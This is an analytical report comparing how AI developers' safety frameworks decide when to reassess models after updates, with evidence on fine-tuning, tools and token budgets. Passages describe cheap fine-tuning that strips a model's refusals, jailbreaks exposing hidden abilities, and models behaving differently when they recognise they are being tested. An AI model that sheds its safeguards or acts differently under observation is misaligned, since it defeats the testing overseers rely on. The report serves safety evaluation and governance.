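In the passage METR quotes, the chief scientist of Cohere, which develops AI for businesses, decides whether a product is ready for customers on the basis of "final, multi-faceted evaluations and testing". Testing therefore comes before launch, which is the closest Cohere comes to a rule on timing. It doesn't mention tests at set points in training or after an update. Customers may run further tests before they launch products built on Cohere's models, and Cohere offers to help them.

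This division of work makes some sense, because a customer who adds tools to a model knows about the change before Cohere does. But it suits ordinary business risks better than severe ones, since a bank is unlikely to test whether its chatbot can help with a biological weapon. Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code.

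NVIDIA relies on "early detection of potential risks" and on mechanisms to pause development. It combines formal evaluations with reviews and interviews in which engineers can describe early warning signs, since an engineer may well notice a change that a benchmark misses. But "early" doesn't specify a date or event, and the passages METR quotes don't require NVIDIA to repeat an evaluation. NVIDIA also bases a model's risk categories on its capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. A change in any of these should logically lead to a reassessment, though NVIDIA doesn't say so.

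METR doesn't explain why it left Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI out of its count for evaluation timing. The likely reason is that its definition requires concrete timelines. NVIDIA gives none, and the August 2025 xAI framework that METR examined sets conditions for deployment but no testing schedule. Cohere's exclusion is harder to explain, because a test before launch has a definite time, and METR counted other companies whose quoted passages also lack a rule for updates.

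### Signatories with no framework

In December 2025, METR listed six signatories of the Seoul commitments as having no framework. Two of them, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (which now operates as Z.ai), still had none when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. METR's list remains the latest evidence for the other four, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, and no framework from any of them has come to light since. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud also have no framework, but they did not sign the commitments.

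The six signatories have no frameworks of their own, only the general promise on timing in the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute found no report of dangerous-capability tests for Mistral Large 3. Z.ai published a score of 43.2 per cent for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, which measures whether AI can find security flaws in real software. It presented the score as a measure of performance and has published no threshold at which a higher score would require further assessment.

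## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: three other ways to define the change that matters

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, unlike Z.ai, have rules under which a large enough gain in capability can require a new assessment or public report, but each judges that gain differently. Until February 2026, Anthropic measured how far a model had advanced since the last full assessment. OpenAI asks whether a model could pose a severe risk that its existing safeguards don't address. Google DeepMind looks for new capabilities or better performance in later versions of a model.

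### Anthropic's "notably more capable" model

Under Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic began with a preliminary assessment, a form of screening, of new models and, where needed, existing ones. It was looking for any model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic's name for a full assessment. A model qualified in either of two ways:

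- Its results on automated tests in risk-relevant domains had improved by the equivalent of at least four times the effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's capabilities had accumulated.

If neither had happened, the model needed no further testing unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided otherwise.

Effective compute expresses a gain in performance as the extra training compute that would have produced it with the same methods. Suppose the last assessed model used 10^25 operations and scored 50 on a set of coding and science tasks, and the scaling trend predicts that a model built in the same way with 4 × 10^25 operations would score 60. A new model that scores 60 counts as a fourfold increase in effective compute, even if Anthropic used better methods and needed only 2 × 10^25 operations to train it.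 Under a rule that counts raw compute, such as Meta's, the increase would be only twofold.

Because the baseline was the last model with a comprehensive assessment, small increases accumulated across models. Three successive increases of 1.8 times each would have reached 5.8 times the baseline (1.8 × 1.8 × 1.8), exceeding the factor of four.

Anthropic's effective compute measure might miss gains from reinforcement learning, because Anthropic defined it for pretrained models and planned to track it during the main training run. These gains were becoming more important. OpenAI noted in its April 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before.

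The six-month test was meant to catch gains from post-training, better prompting and scaffolding. Anthropic counted these gains in calendar time because it had no way to measure them. A model could therefore need a new assessment even if its weights hadn't changed. But if six weeks of post-training produced a sudden jump in hacking skill, the assessment could still be months away unless the Responsible Scaling Officer stepped in.

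Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set the interval at three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it doubled the interval to six months. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This explanation is plausible, because the same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. A critic could fairly reply that Anthropic loosened a rule just after missing it. But the lapse was visible only because the rule set an exact deadline, which a promise to retest after "major" updates does not.

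Version 2.2 also took account of how close a model was to a capability threshold, which Amazon's update clause does not. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were in place. Testers also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of testing.

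### Risk Reports every three to six months

Anthropic dropped both tests, along with the preliminary assessment, when it rewrote the policy as Version 3.0 in February 2026. The timing rules in the current Version 3.4 apply to Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes what its models can do, how it limits the dangers and how much risk remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. Section 3.1 contains three duties to publish.

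| Event | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months have passed since the last Risk Report | A Risk Report on all publicly deployed models and some internal ones | No more than 30 days after the date whose state of affairs it describes |
| Public deployment of a model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public | An analysis of that model's risks | On deployment |
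| A finding that a model in internal use could pose risks significantly greater than those of all such models | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the finding |

For internal models, only two kinds of risk count: high-stakes misalignment, in which a model with access to sensitive systems might carry out sabotage, and automated research and development. A Risk Report includes an internal model if Anthropic has determined that these risks could significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. Regardless, it must include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

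If Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 March, the next is due between June and September. That next report would cover a slightly better model that goes on sale in April, but a much better one needs a published analysis when it goes on sale. If Anthropic starts using a more dangerous model internally in April and recognizes the danger in May, it has 30 days from then, until June, to publish. The policy sets no deadline for recognizing the danger, so the 30 days could begin long after staff started using the model.

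In Version 3.0, from February, Anthropic compared a new public model with the models in its most recent Risk Report. It now compares the new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in system cards. The change probably dates from Version 3.3 in May, when Anthropic said it had refined its approach to updates between reports.

Suppose the last Risk Report covers model A, a system card then analyses the much stronger model B, and Anthropic next releases model C, which is slightly stronger than B. Under the February rule, C would need its own analysis because it is far ahead of A. Under the current rule, it probably wouldn't. This avoids repetition, but it also lets a brief passage in a system card raise the baseline. The current rule lists the relevant risks as chemical or biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, "or" automated research. Taken literally, that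 "or" means a system card that discussed only biological risk for B would make B part of the baseline for C, even if nobody had publicly analysed whether B could automate research. The next Risk Report should correct any such gap within six months.

### What Anthropic gained and gave up

Outsiders can check the schedule much more easily than effective compute, which only Anthropic could calculate. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Besides capabilities, each Risk Report must cover noteworthy changes to Anthropic's safeguards since the previous report. A relaxed content filter, which Amazon's clause does not cover, should therefore appear in the next report if it makes a real difference.

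Anthropic no longer has a rule for when to test. Version 2.2 specified which models needed a comprehensive assessment, while Version 3.4 specifies when to publish a Risk Report. The report must contain evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy doesn't require new results, so a report could reuse last year's scores for an old model. Anthropic also gives no number for "significantly more capable", whereas it previously used a factor of four.

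The consequences of an assessment have changed too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Under Version 2.2, if a comprehensive assessment couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed it. Now the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve a report that relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks anyway.

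Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't control the total risk from AI, and that the world might become less safe if Anthropic paused while less careful developers carried on. This argument is about safeguards and pauses, so it isn't a reason to remove the rules on when to test.

An entry in Anthropic's update log from two weeks before the rewrite suggests a better explanation: a test that picks out the few models worth a closer look is less useful once every new flagship might be near a threshold. The company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

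Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his own views and not Anthropic's, that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company has to abandon an exact rule in public and give reasons, but can lower its standards under a vague one without anyone noticing.

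A Risk Report also doesn't have to cover large cyberattacks. It must cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research, and Anthropic may add other threats. Anthropic didn't set a threshold for cyber operations in version 2.2 either, but it did promise to test for them.

### OpenAI: risks that no existing report covers

The test in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) depends on two internal documents. A Capabilities Report records a model's results on tests for dangerous abilities. A Safeguards Report describes how the model could cause severe harm in a planned deployment, OpenAI's protections, how well they work and how much risk remains.

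OpenAI's framework applies to any "new or updated deployment" with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses the associated risks. It sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An improvement of any size matters if it might take a model over a threshold, though it may not matter if the safeguards already cover the resulting risk.

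"Plausible chance" is a low bar, since OpenAI doesn't have to expect a model to reach the threshold. The reference to an existing report limits the rule. Suppose OpenAI has rated a model High for biology and written a Safeguards Report for it. An update then makes the model noticeably more helpful to a novice trying to make a weapon, but leaves it far from Critical. OpenAI could say that the existing report already addresses the High-level risks. Whether that is right depends on how the report reached its conclusion. Even if OpenAI's monitors catch most misuse, the remaining risk grows as the model becomes more useful to the people they miss.

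OpenAI lists four examples of deployments that the framework covers.

The clearest trigger for a new assessment is an ordinary release. It applies to "every frontier model" that OpenAI plans to deploy externally, such as its reasoning models o1 and o3, but OpenAI doesn't define "frontier".

The next example is any agentic system (one that carries out tasks on its own) that substantially advances the capability frontier. This includes significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use, so an assessment may be due long before a public release. Amazon's firm rule, by contrast, applies only before deployment.

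OpenAI also includes significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding important features. These changes count if the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report is "no longer reasonably applicable". Giving a model a code runner could therefore qualify even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI's rule is similar to Microsoft's rule on changes to a model's risk profile, but it isn't limited to models that have already passed a screening.

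The last example is an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs) with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. The word "unexpectedly" seems to exclude an update that OpenAI expected to be much better, though the general test would still cover that update if it might reach a threshold. The example is also circular, like any capability trigger, because OpenAI has to know how much a model's capability has increased before it can tell whether the trigger applies, and the framework doesn't require a quick check of every update.

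A footnote adds a presumption like Meta's. If a model hasn't crossed a High threshold, versions that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from it (quantizing stores the weights less precisely to save memory) ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is narrower than Meta's presumption, which applies to non-material changes at any rating.

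OpenAI runs automated "Scalable Evaluations" on every covered model before deployment, and decides in advance which scores would indicate that the model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. Microsoft also tests in two stages, but its initial screen tests for general abilities. OpenAI's automated tests look for dangerous ones, so they are more likely to catch an improvement limited to virology.

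The Safety Advisory Group also decides whether the framework covers unclear cases. Amazon and Meta don't name anyone to make this decision. However, someone has to bring the case to the group, and an engineer who considers an update routine may never do so.

OpenAI can apply the framework to a model still in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. It did so with Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August 2026, a few days after new internal evaluations, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. The test should work this way, because a plausible chance that the model was Critical was enough to prompt action weeks before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

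In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra has now reached one, and no later version is known, although OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August.

### OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet new laws, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new framework has a lower bar for severity; for example, it covers a model's material contribution to a single incident with more than 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or serious injuries.

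For models subject to the EU AI Act, OpenAI promises to carry out a risk assessment and update its report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to think that its basis for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. Under its own framework, xAI "may" run tests when it has the same kind of doubt, but it doesn't have to.

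OpenAI also has something like a calendar trigger, since it decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. So OpenAI must make a decision every six months, but it may decide not to update the report. The exception for a planned release is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify what happens if the release is delayed.

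Between full assessments, OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. This is as optional as xAI's list, but OpenAI also has the Preparedness Framework, which requires tests for any update that meets its conditions.

OpenAI also promises that when it accepts a model's risks, it will record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. This could be more useful than the general triggers because it could give each model its own list of triggers. For example, if OpenAI considers a model safe because customers can't fine-tune it, the record should list fine-tuning access as a reason to reassess the model. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish these lists.

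### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quoted a company spokesperson, Shaokyi Amdo, who said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is dated the next day, so the 2023 version was in force at the release.

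GPT-4.1 was a large step forward by one measure. It scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. When the model came to ChatGPT in May, TechCrunch (2025) noted that AI researchers had criticized the missing report and accused OpenAI of lowering its transparency standards.

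OpenAI gave fuller reasons at that point. Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 added no new modalities or "ways of interacting with the model" and did not "surpass o3 in intelligence" (McKay, *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*). OpenAI also launched a Safety Evaluations Hub, a website with safety test results for its models.

The two sides used different baselines. GPT-4.1 was a major improvement over GPT-4o, the model that many developers would be replacing, but it didn't advance the frontier beyond o3. The scope test used OpenAI's best model as the baseline, so the size of the improvement over GPT-4o was irrelevant.

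OpenAI's position is reasonable if the only question is whether the release created a new severe risk. In version 2, the company reported that even without safeguards, its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose such risks, and a weaker model would presumably be safer still. But this inference depends on GPT-4.1 being weaker in every relevant dangerous ability. "Intelligence" is a general measure, and a model built for programming could be weaker than o3 overall but match or beat it at a particular hacking task. A short published comparison of the two models' dangerous abilities would have shown whether GPT-4.1 was weaker in those areas.

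The missing system card shows that a company can exempt a release from its normal reporting by deciding that the model isn't "frontier". Outsiders then can't tell what testing took place, though the missing card doesn't show that OpenAI skipped its tests. Version 2 allows the same decision, since it doesn't define "frontier" and commits OpenAI to publishing results only for "major deployments". Under Anthropic's current policy, the next Risk Report would include a model like GPT-4.1 whether or not anyone considered it frontier, because the report covers every model on public sale.

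### Google DeepMind: how a reason became a condition

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) required a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It required another for later versions of the model with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google DeepMind explained that such a change might alter the model's risks or undermine the company's reasons for accepting them.

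To detect these changes, Google DeepMind ran automated benchmarks on candidate versions, for example after a pre-training or post-training run. The benchmarks covered areas such as coding, reasoning, multilingual ability and general capability. If the results showed a material gain, the company ran "early warning evaluations", which test directly for dangerous abilities. Their alert thresholds are a safety margin below the danger level, which Google DeepMind calls a Critical Capability Level, so that a model that keeps improving sets off an alert before it can reach that level between assessments.

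The duty to reassess lasted "until the model is retired or we deploy a more capable model". If Google kept selling an older model after releasing a better one, it could improve the older one without assessing it again. This gap mattered because customers often stay with cheaper, older models.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Version 3.1, replaced those rules on 17 April 2026. The assessment of a new frontier model now has to come before its first external deployment, though trials with a small group of trusted testers may be exempt. For later versions, a further assessment depends on two conditions:

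- The model has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance.
- Google DeepMind believes that this gain "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

Version 3.0 called for reassessing a model because a gain might undermine the justification. Under Version 3.1, the company reassesses only if it believes a gain might do so. A large improvement in translation would have required a new assessment under the old wording, but probably doesn't now. The change saves effort on harmless gains, but somebody must now judge a gain's effect on risk before the assessment designed to measure that effect. The glossary's example of a qualifying gain is a version that reaches a Critical Capability Level for the first time, which is what a full assessment is supposed to find out.

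Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem by saying it "may" run lighter versions of its early warning evaluations to confirm that a model remains below the danger levels. These would provide direct evidence, but they are optional. The company can instead rely on general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size and origin, which could miss a narrow dangerous skill.

Other changes improve the rule. The 2025 version didn't identify a baseline, but Google DeepMind now compares each model version with the last checkpoint that had a full assessment, so small gains add up. It has also removed the clause that ended the duty once a better model appeared, and added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks at a lower level than the critical ones. If a model is stealthy enough and aware enough of its situation that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control,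 Google DeepMind will assess the remaining risk "periodically", although it sets no interval.

The glossary also distinguishes updates from new models by counting two versions as the same model if their base capabilities come primarily from the same "foundational training run". xAI has no such rule, and described Grok 4.1 as both a new model and an update. The definition could become a weakness as post-training grows, because a version with much more reinforcement learning might be far more capable and still count as the same model. The two conditions would then apply instead of the automatic assessment.

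The change log describes the revision of these rules only as "more detail on our risk management process", so a reader could easily miss the added condition. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, noted that this was the only version without a press release. The review found the framework better overall, mainly because of the tracked levels and stricter security, but still reliant on internal judgment "with limited external accountability". For example, the rule on later versions depends on what the company believes and doesn't require it to publish its reasons.

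### What each rule measures

| Framework | What has to change | Baseline | Fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 2.2 | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Six months, in effect |
| Anthropic, Version 3.4 | Significantly greater capability, or significantly greater risk for internal models | All models whose risks Anthropic has analysed in public | Risk Report every three to six months |
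| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks the safeguards don't address | Existing Safeguards Reports | None |
| Google DeepMind, Version 3.0 | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Not stated | None |
| Google DeepMind, Version 3.1 | The same, if the gain could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | Last checkpoint with a full assessment | None for most models |

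Anthropic's old rule was based on how much a model had advanced. Its great advantage was that nobody had to decide whether a gain was dangerous before testing for danger. But it wasted some work, because a fourfold advance required the same comprehensive assessment whether the model was far from any threshold or close to one.

OpenAI's rule is based on the risk that existing safeguards don't cover. In principle this is the best of the three rules, because harm comes from risks that safeguards fail to contain, regardless of how large a change produced them. It also covers changes that don't alter the model's weights. But it depends on OpenAI's knowledge of its own models. If an earlier test underestimated a model, OpenAI may see no plausible chance of the model reaching a threshold it has already passed. A rule based on distance or time would at least lead to another test.

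Google DeepMind's rule was originally based on change from an earlier version, and has since become more like Anthropic's and OpenAI's. It now compares a model with the last assessed checkpoint, as Anthropic's did, and its condition that a capability gain must threaten the company's justification resembles OpenAI's question about existing safeguards. The rule is narrower than either because the gain must also be material. A newly discovered jailbreak could undermine the justification without counting as a material gain, because the model would be no more capable. Google DeepMind may revise its view of the remaining risk after such a discovery, but the rule on later versions doesn't require it to.

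### More exact than the other four companies, up to a point

Anthropic and Google DeepMind's clearest advantage over Amazon is that they specify what they compare a new version with, while Amazon could compare each update with the one just before it. Meta has a good baseline for compute but none for gains in capability. OpenAI doesn't use an earlier model as its baseline, but it can check a change against the fixed record in its reports.

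All three companies also make firmer commitments than xAI about updated models. Anthropic "will" publish an analysis, OpenAI's framework "applies to" updated deployments that meet its test, and Google DeepMind requires a further assessment when both conditions hold. But each commitment applies only once the company has judged a gain to be significant, plausible or material.

Anthropic's interval of three to six months is the strictest for a public report. Microsoft's six-monthly screening is better for finding out whether a model has changed, because it requires new tests. The Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's rule for later versions set no interval, so a model that nobody updates can go without a new assessment, as it can under Amazon's framework.

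None of the three companies now publishes a number for how large a capability gain must be to require action. Anthropic had one, a factor of four, but has dropped it. Outsiders with the right data could check Microsoft's one-third threshold for fine-tuning or Meta's 75 per cent mark on simple hacking tests, but they have no comparable figure for "significantly more capable", "plausible chance" or "material increase".

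## Whether updates short of a new model change its risk

Companies judge their own updates, and how much this matters depends on how often changes smaller than a new model increase risk. If fine-tuning, new tools and longer reasoning rarely do, a company can reasonably test a model at release and apply the result to later versions, as Meta presumes it can after smaller changes. If they often increase risk, the company needs to test at set intervals, as Anthropic's former six-month rule required, or keep a running total of small gains.

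In hacking and programming, the same model can do far better with different software around it or a larger budget. In some other fields, extra resources add almost nothing. Most of the studies use ordinary benchmarks, and only the cyber tests come close to measuring danger itself.

### Further training on the same base model

Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a model after training, such as better prompting and tool use, raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have.

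Reinforcement learning alone has since produced very large gains. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, which it made by applying reinforcement learning to an existing base model. The training raised the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from about 16 per cent to more than 70 per cent. A contest score doesn't measure danger, but this one shows a very large difference in ability between two versions that Google DeepMind's glossary would probably count as one model.

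GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, is a less clear example because a new base model could explain some of its differences from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says in its system card, which the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that this is the first model it has released externally that meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. In biology, Mowshowitz found that scores fell slightly on the tests for the High level and rose only a little on those for the Critical level. Asking only whether the update was "major" would therefore have given a company the wrong answer for one of these areas.

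### Tools and scaffolding

*Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark of judgments about scientific ideas, compares models with and without tools. All the evidence comes from a frozen collection that predates the events in question, so tools can improve a model's results only by helping it use that collection better. On one group of tasks, called Faculty, accuracy rose from near zero to roughly two-thirds when models had tools and up to 50 messages, but other groups gained much less. As the message limit increased, Claude models improved most steeply, while GPT models tended to level off earlier. Because the gains vary by task and model, a company can't test a model without tools and add a standard allowance for them.

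Even settings that users never see can change how well a model performs. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports tests of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of puzzle games. The official test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a method called compaction. Without retraining or more computation, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced about one-sixth as much text.

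### GPT-6.2 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, and a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The organisation behind the benchmark, ARC Prize, now reports results from two setups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal software and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one uses the developer's own methods for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives these scores for the earlier Astra model:

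| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Longer reasoning made a large difference in the standard setup but almost none in the adapted one. So the effect of one change can depend on another, which is a problem for any framework that considers updates one at a time.

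In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and ARC Prize confirmed the result, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It reached that score only with the adapted setup (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

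The choice of software therefore changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points. Moving from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra added only 7.6 points on the standard setup and 0.1 on the adapted one, where the score was already about as high as the test could measure. A company that screened with the adapted setup would have seen no reason to examine the new model further, even though it had just reached a new threshold for self-improvement.

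None of this shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is dangerous. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed mechanics and closed-ended goals. One way to meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal. Exploring and planning probably help with that, but neither a perfect puzzle score nor one of 70.3 per cent shows whether a model can do it. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity on other evidence.

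The result shows that a test can badly underestimate a model when it runs the model with different software from what people use. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its coding product Codex with retained reasoning and compaction. The standard setup is fair for comparing developers, but a safety assessment should use the adapted setup or a stronger one.

### More computation at the time of use

Even without an update, a model can also do more if someone lets it work for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security firm Irregular each gave frontier models a set of private hacking tasks with unusually large token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that models solved about 8 per cent of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million, the maximum per attempt.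 Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models gained less from the extra tokens than those released in November 2025. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and AISI couldn't fully separate the effect of its scaffolding from that of the models.

A follow-up, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, estimates the longest hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found, using the smaller budget, that the length doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. At that pace, new models would take about 13 months, or 2.8 doublings, to match the sevenfold gain that the larger budget revealed in unchanged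 models.

Testing with a small token budget can miss a model's ability on the hardest tasks first, because longer tasks take more tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. No model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures.

A bigger test budget reveals an ability the model already had. The runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so an attacker could have afforded them too. These results therefore mainly support a larger budget for the first assessment. They also support retesting, because the price of tokens is falling. An attack that costs too much when a company releases a model may be affordable a year later, without any release, fine-tuning run or new tool to signal the change.

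### Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards

Fine-tuning can raise a model's risk without adding any ability, by removing its refusals. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service, broke its safeguards. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum wrote that people with few resources could reach a model's hidden abilities through jailbreaks or basic fine-tuning.

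Its remedy is to test a special version of the model that rarely refuses, perhaps with extra training in the area of concern. If a company did this before release, a later loss of refusals doesn't make the capability results out of date, but it undermines any conclusion that the model was safe because it refused.

A developer can also weaken safeguards by accident, which a trigger based only on capability gains would not detect. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol reports that the two models had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and that OpenAI responded by adjusting how they refuse high-risk requests.

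### Changes that made little difference, and the cost of retesting

On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. But it doesn't always help on security tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) calculated what completed runs would have scored if they had stopped at lower budgets. On the Cybench hacking challenges, success rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a test of defensive investigation, higher-spending runs didn't necessarily do better, and Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at relatively low cost.

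A newer model can also get the same benchmark score as its predecessor. TecStudio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53 on an index of coding ability from the research firm Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-6 Astra.

Retesting after every such update would waste effort, but how much depends on the kind of test. AISI's comparison of tokens with human working time covered 78 hacking tasks. Ten attempts at each, at $10 an attempt, would cost $7,800, or about $400,000 a year for a company that updated its model every week. The companies compared here can easily afford that. The longest tasks cost more, and on a programming benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, one recent model used up to a billion tokens. But automated retesting is still much cheaper than studies of people, and no company could run an exercise like the one Amazon relied on for Nova 2.0 Lite, which had nearly 800 participants,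 for every point release.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests a way around the problem for its most demanding tests, which simulate attacks. Companies could run these tests occasionally to learn how much models in general help an attacker, then apply the findings to particular models that perform similarly.

### Relative assessment: inferring risk by comparison

For ordinary updates, the Forum argues for the common form of screening, which compares the new model with one already tested. It calls this relative capability assessment. A model can pass if it is weaker than one that testers judged safe without safeguards, which is how G42 uses the method. It can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that needed particular safeguards, provided that it gets the same ones.

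If an updated model outperforms every model tested so far, the Forum looks at how close the model is to a threshold. Suppose experts think danger begins at around 80 on some biology test, and scores could be off by ten points. An update that moves a model from 30 to 36 needs no closer study, because a ten-point error would still leave it well short of 80. An update from 68 to 74 is the same size but does need closer study, because the true score could be above 80. An exemption for small updates should therefore cover only models well below a threshold, but Meta's presumption has no such limit.

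The inference depends on a fair comparison. Testers have to give both models the same prompts, tools and budget, and check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability or a refusal to answer. Even then, the inference can fail in several ways.

Newer models gain more from extra computation, so two models that score the same on a small token budget may score very differently on a large one. One recent model in AISI's study could handle hacking tasks of around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of around 4 hours with 50 million. A company should therefore compare models at more than one budget, or at the largest budget an attacker might plausibly pay for.

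Average scores can also mislead. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite. A model with a lower average may therefore still be better at the step where an attacker needs help.

An update may also add an ability that earlier tests didn't cover. The Forum says that a new kind of input or output that helps with laboratory work could call for a thorough assessment, even if the model scores below the frontier on general benchmarks. It says other new features, such as basic computer use, may need no further tests if they add little to what an attacker can already do.

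Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores for the two models are weaker evidence that their risks are similar.

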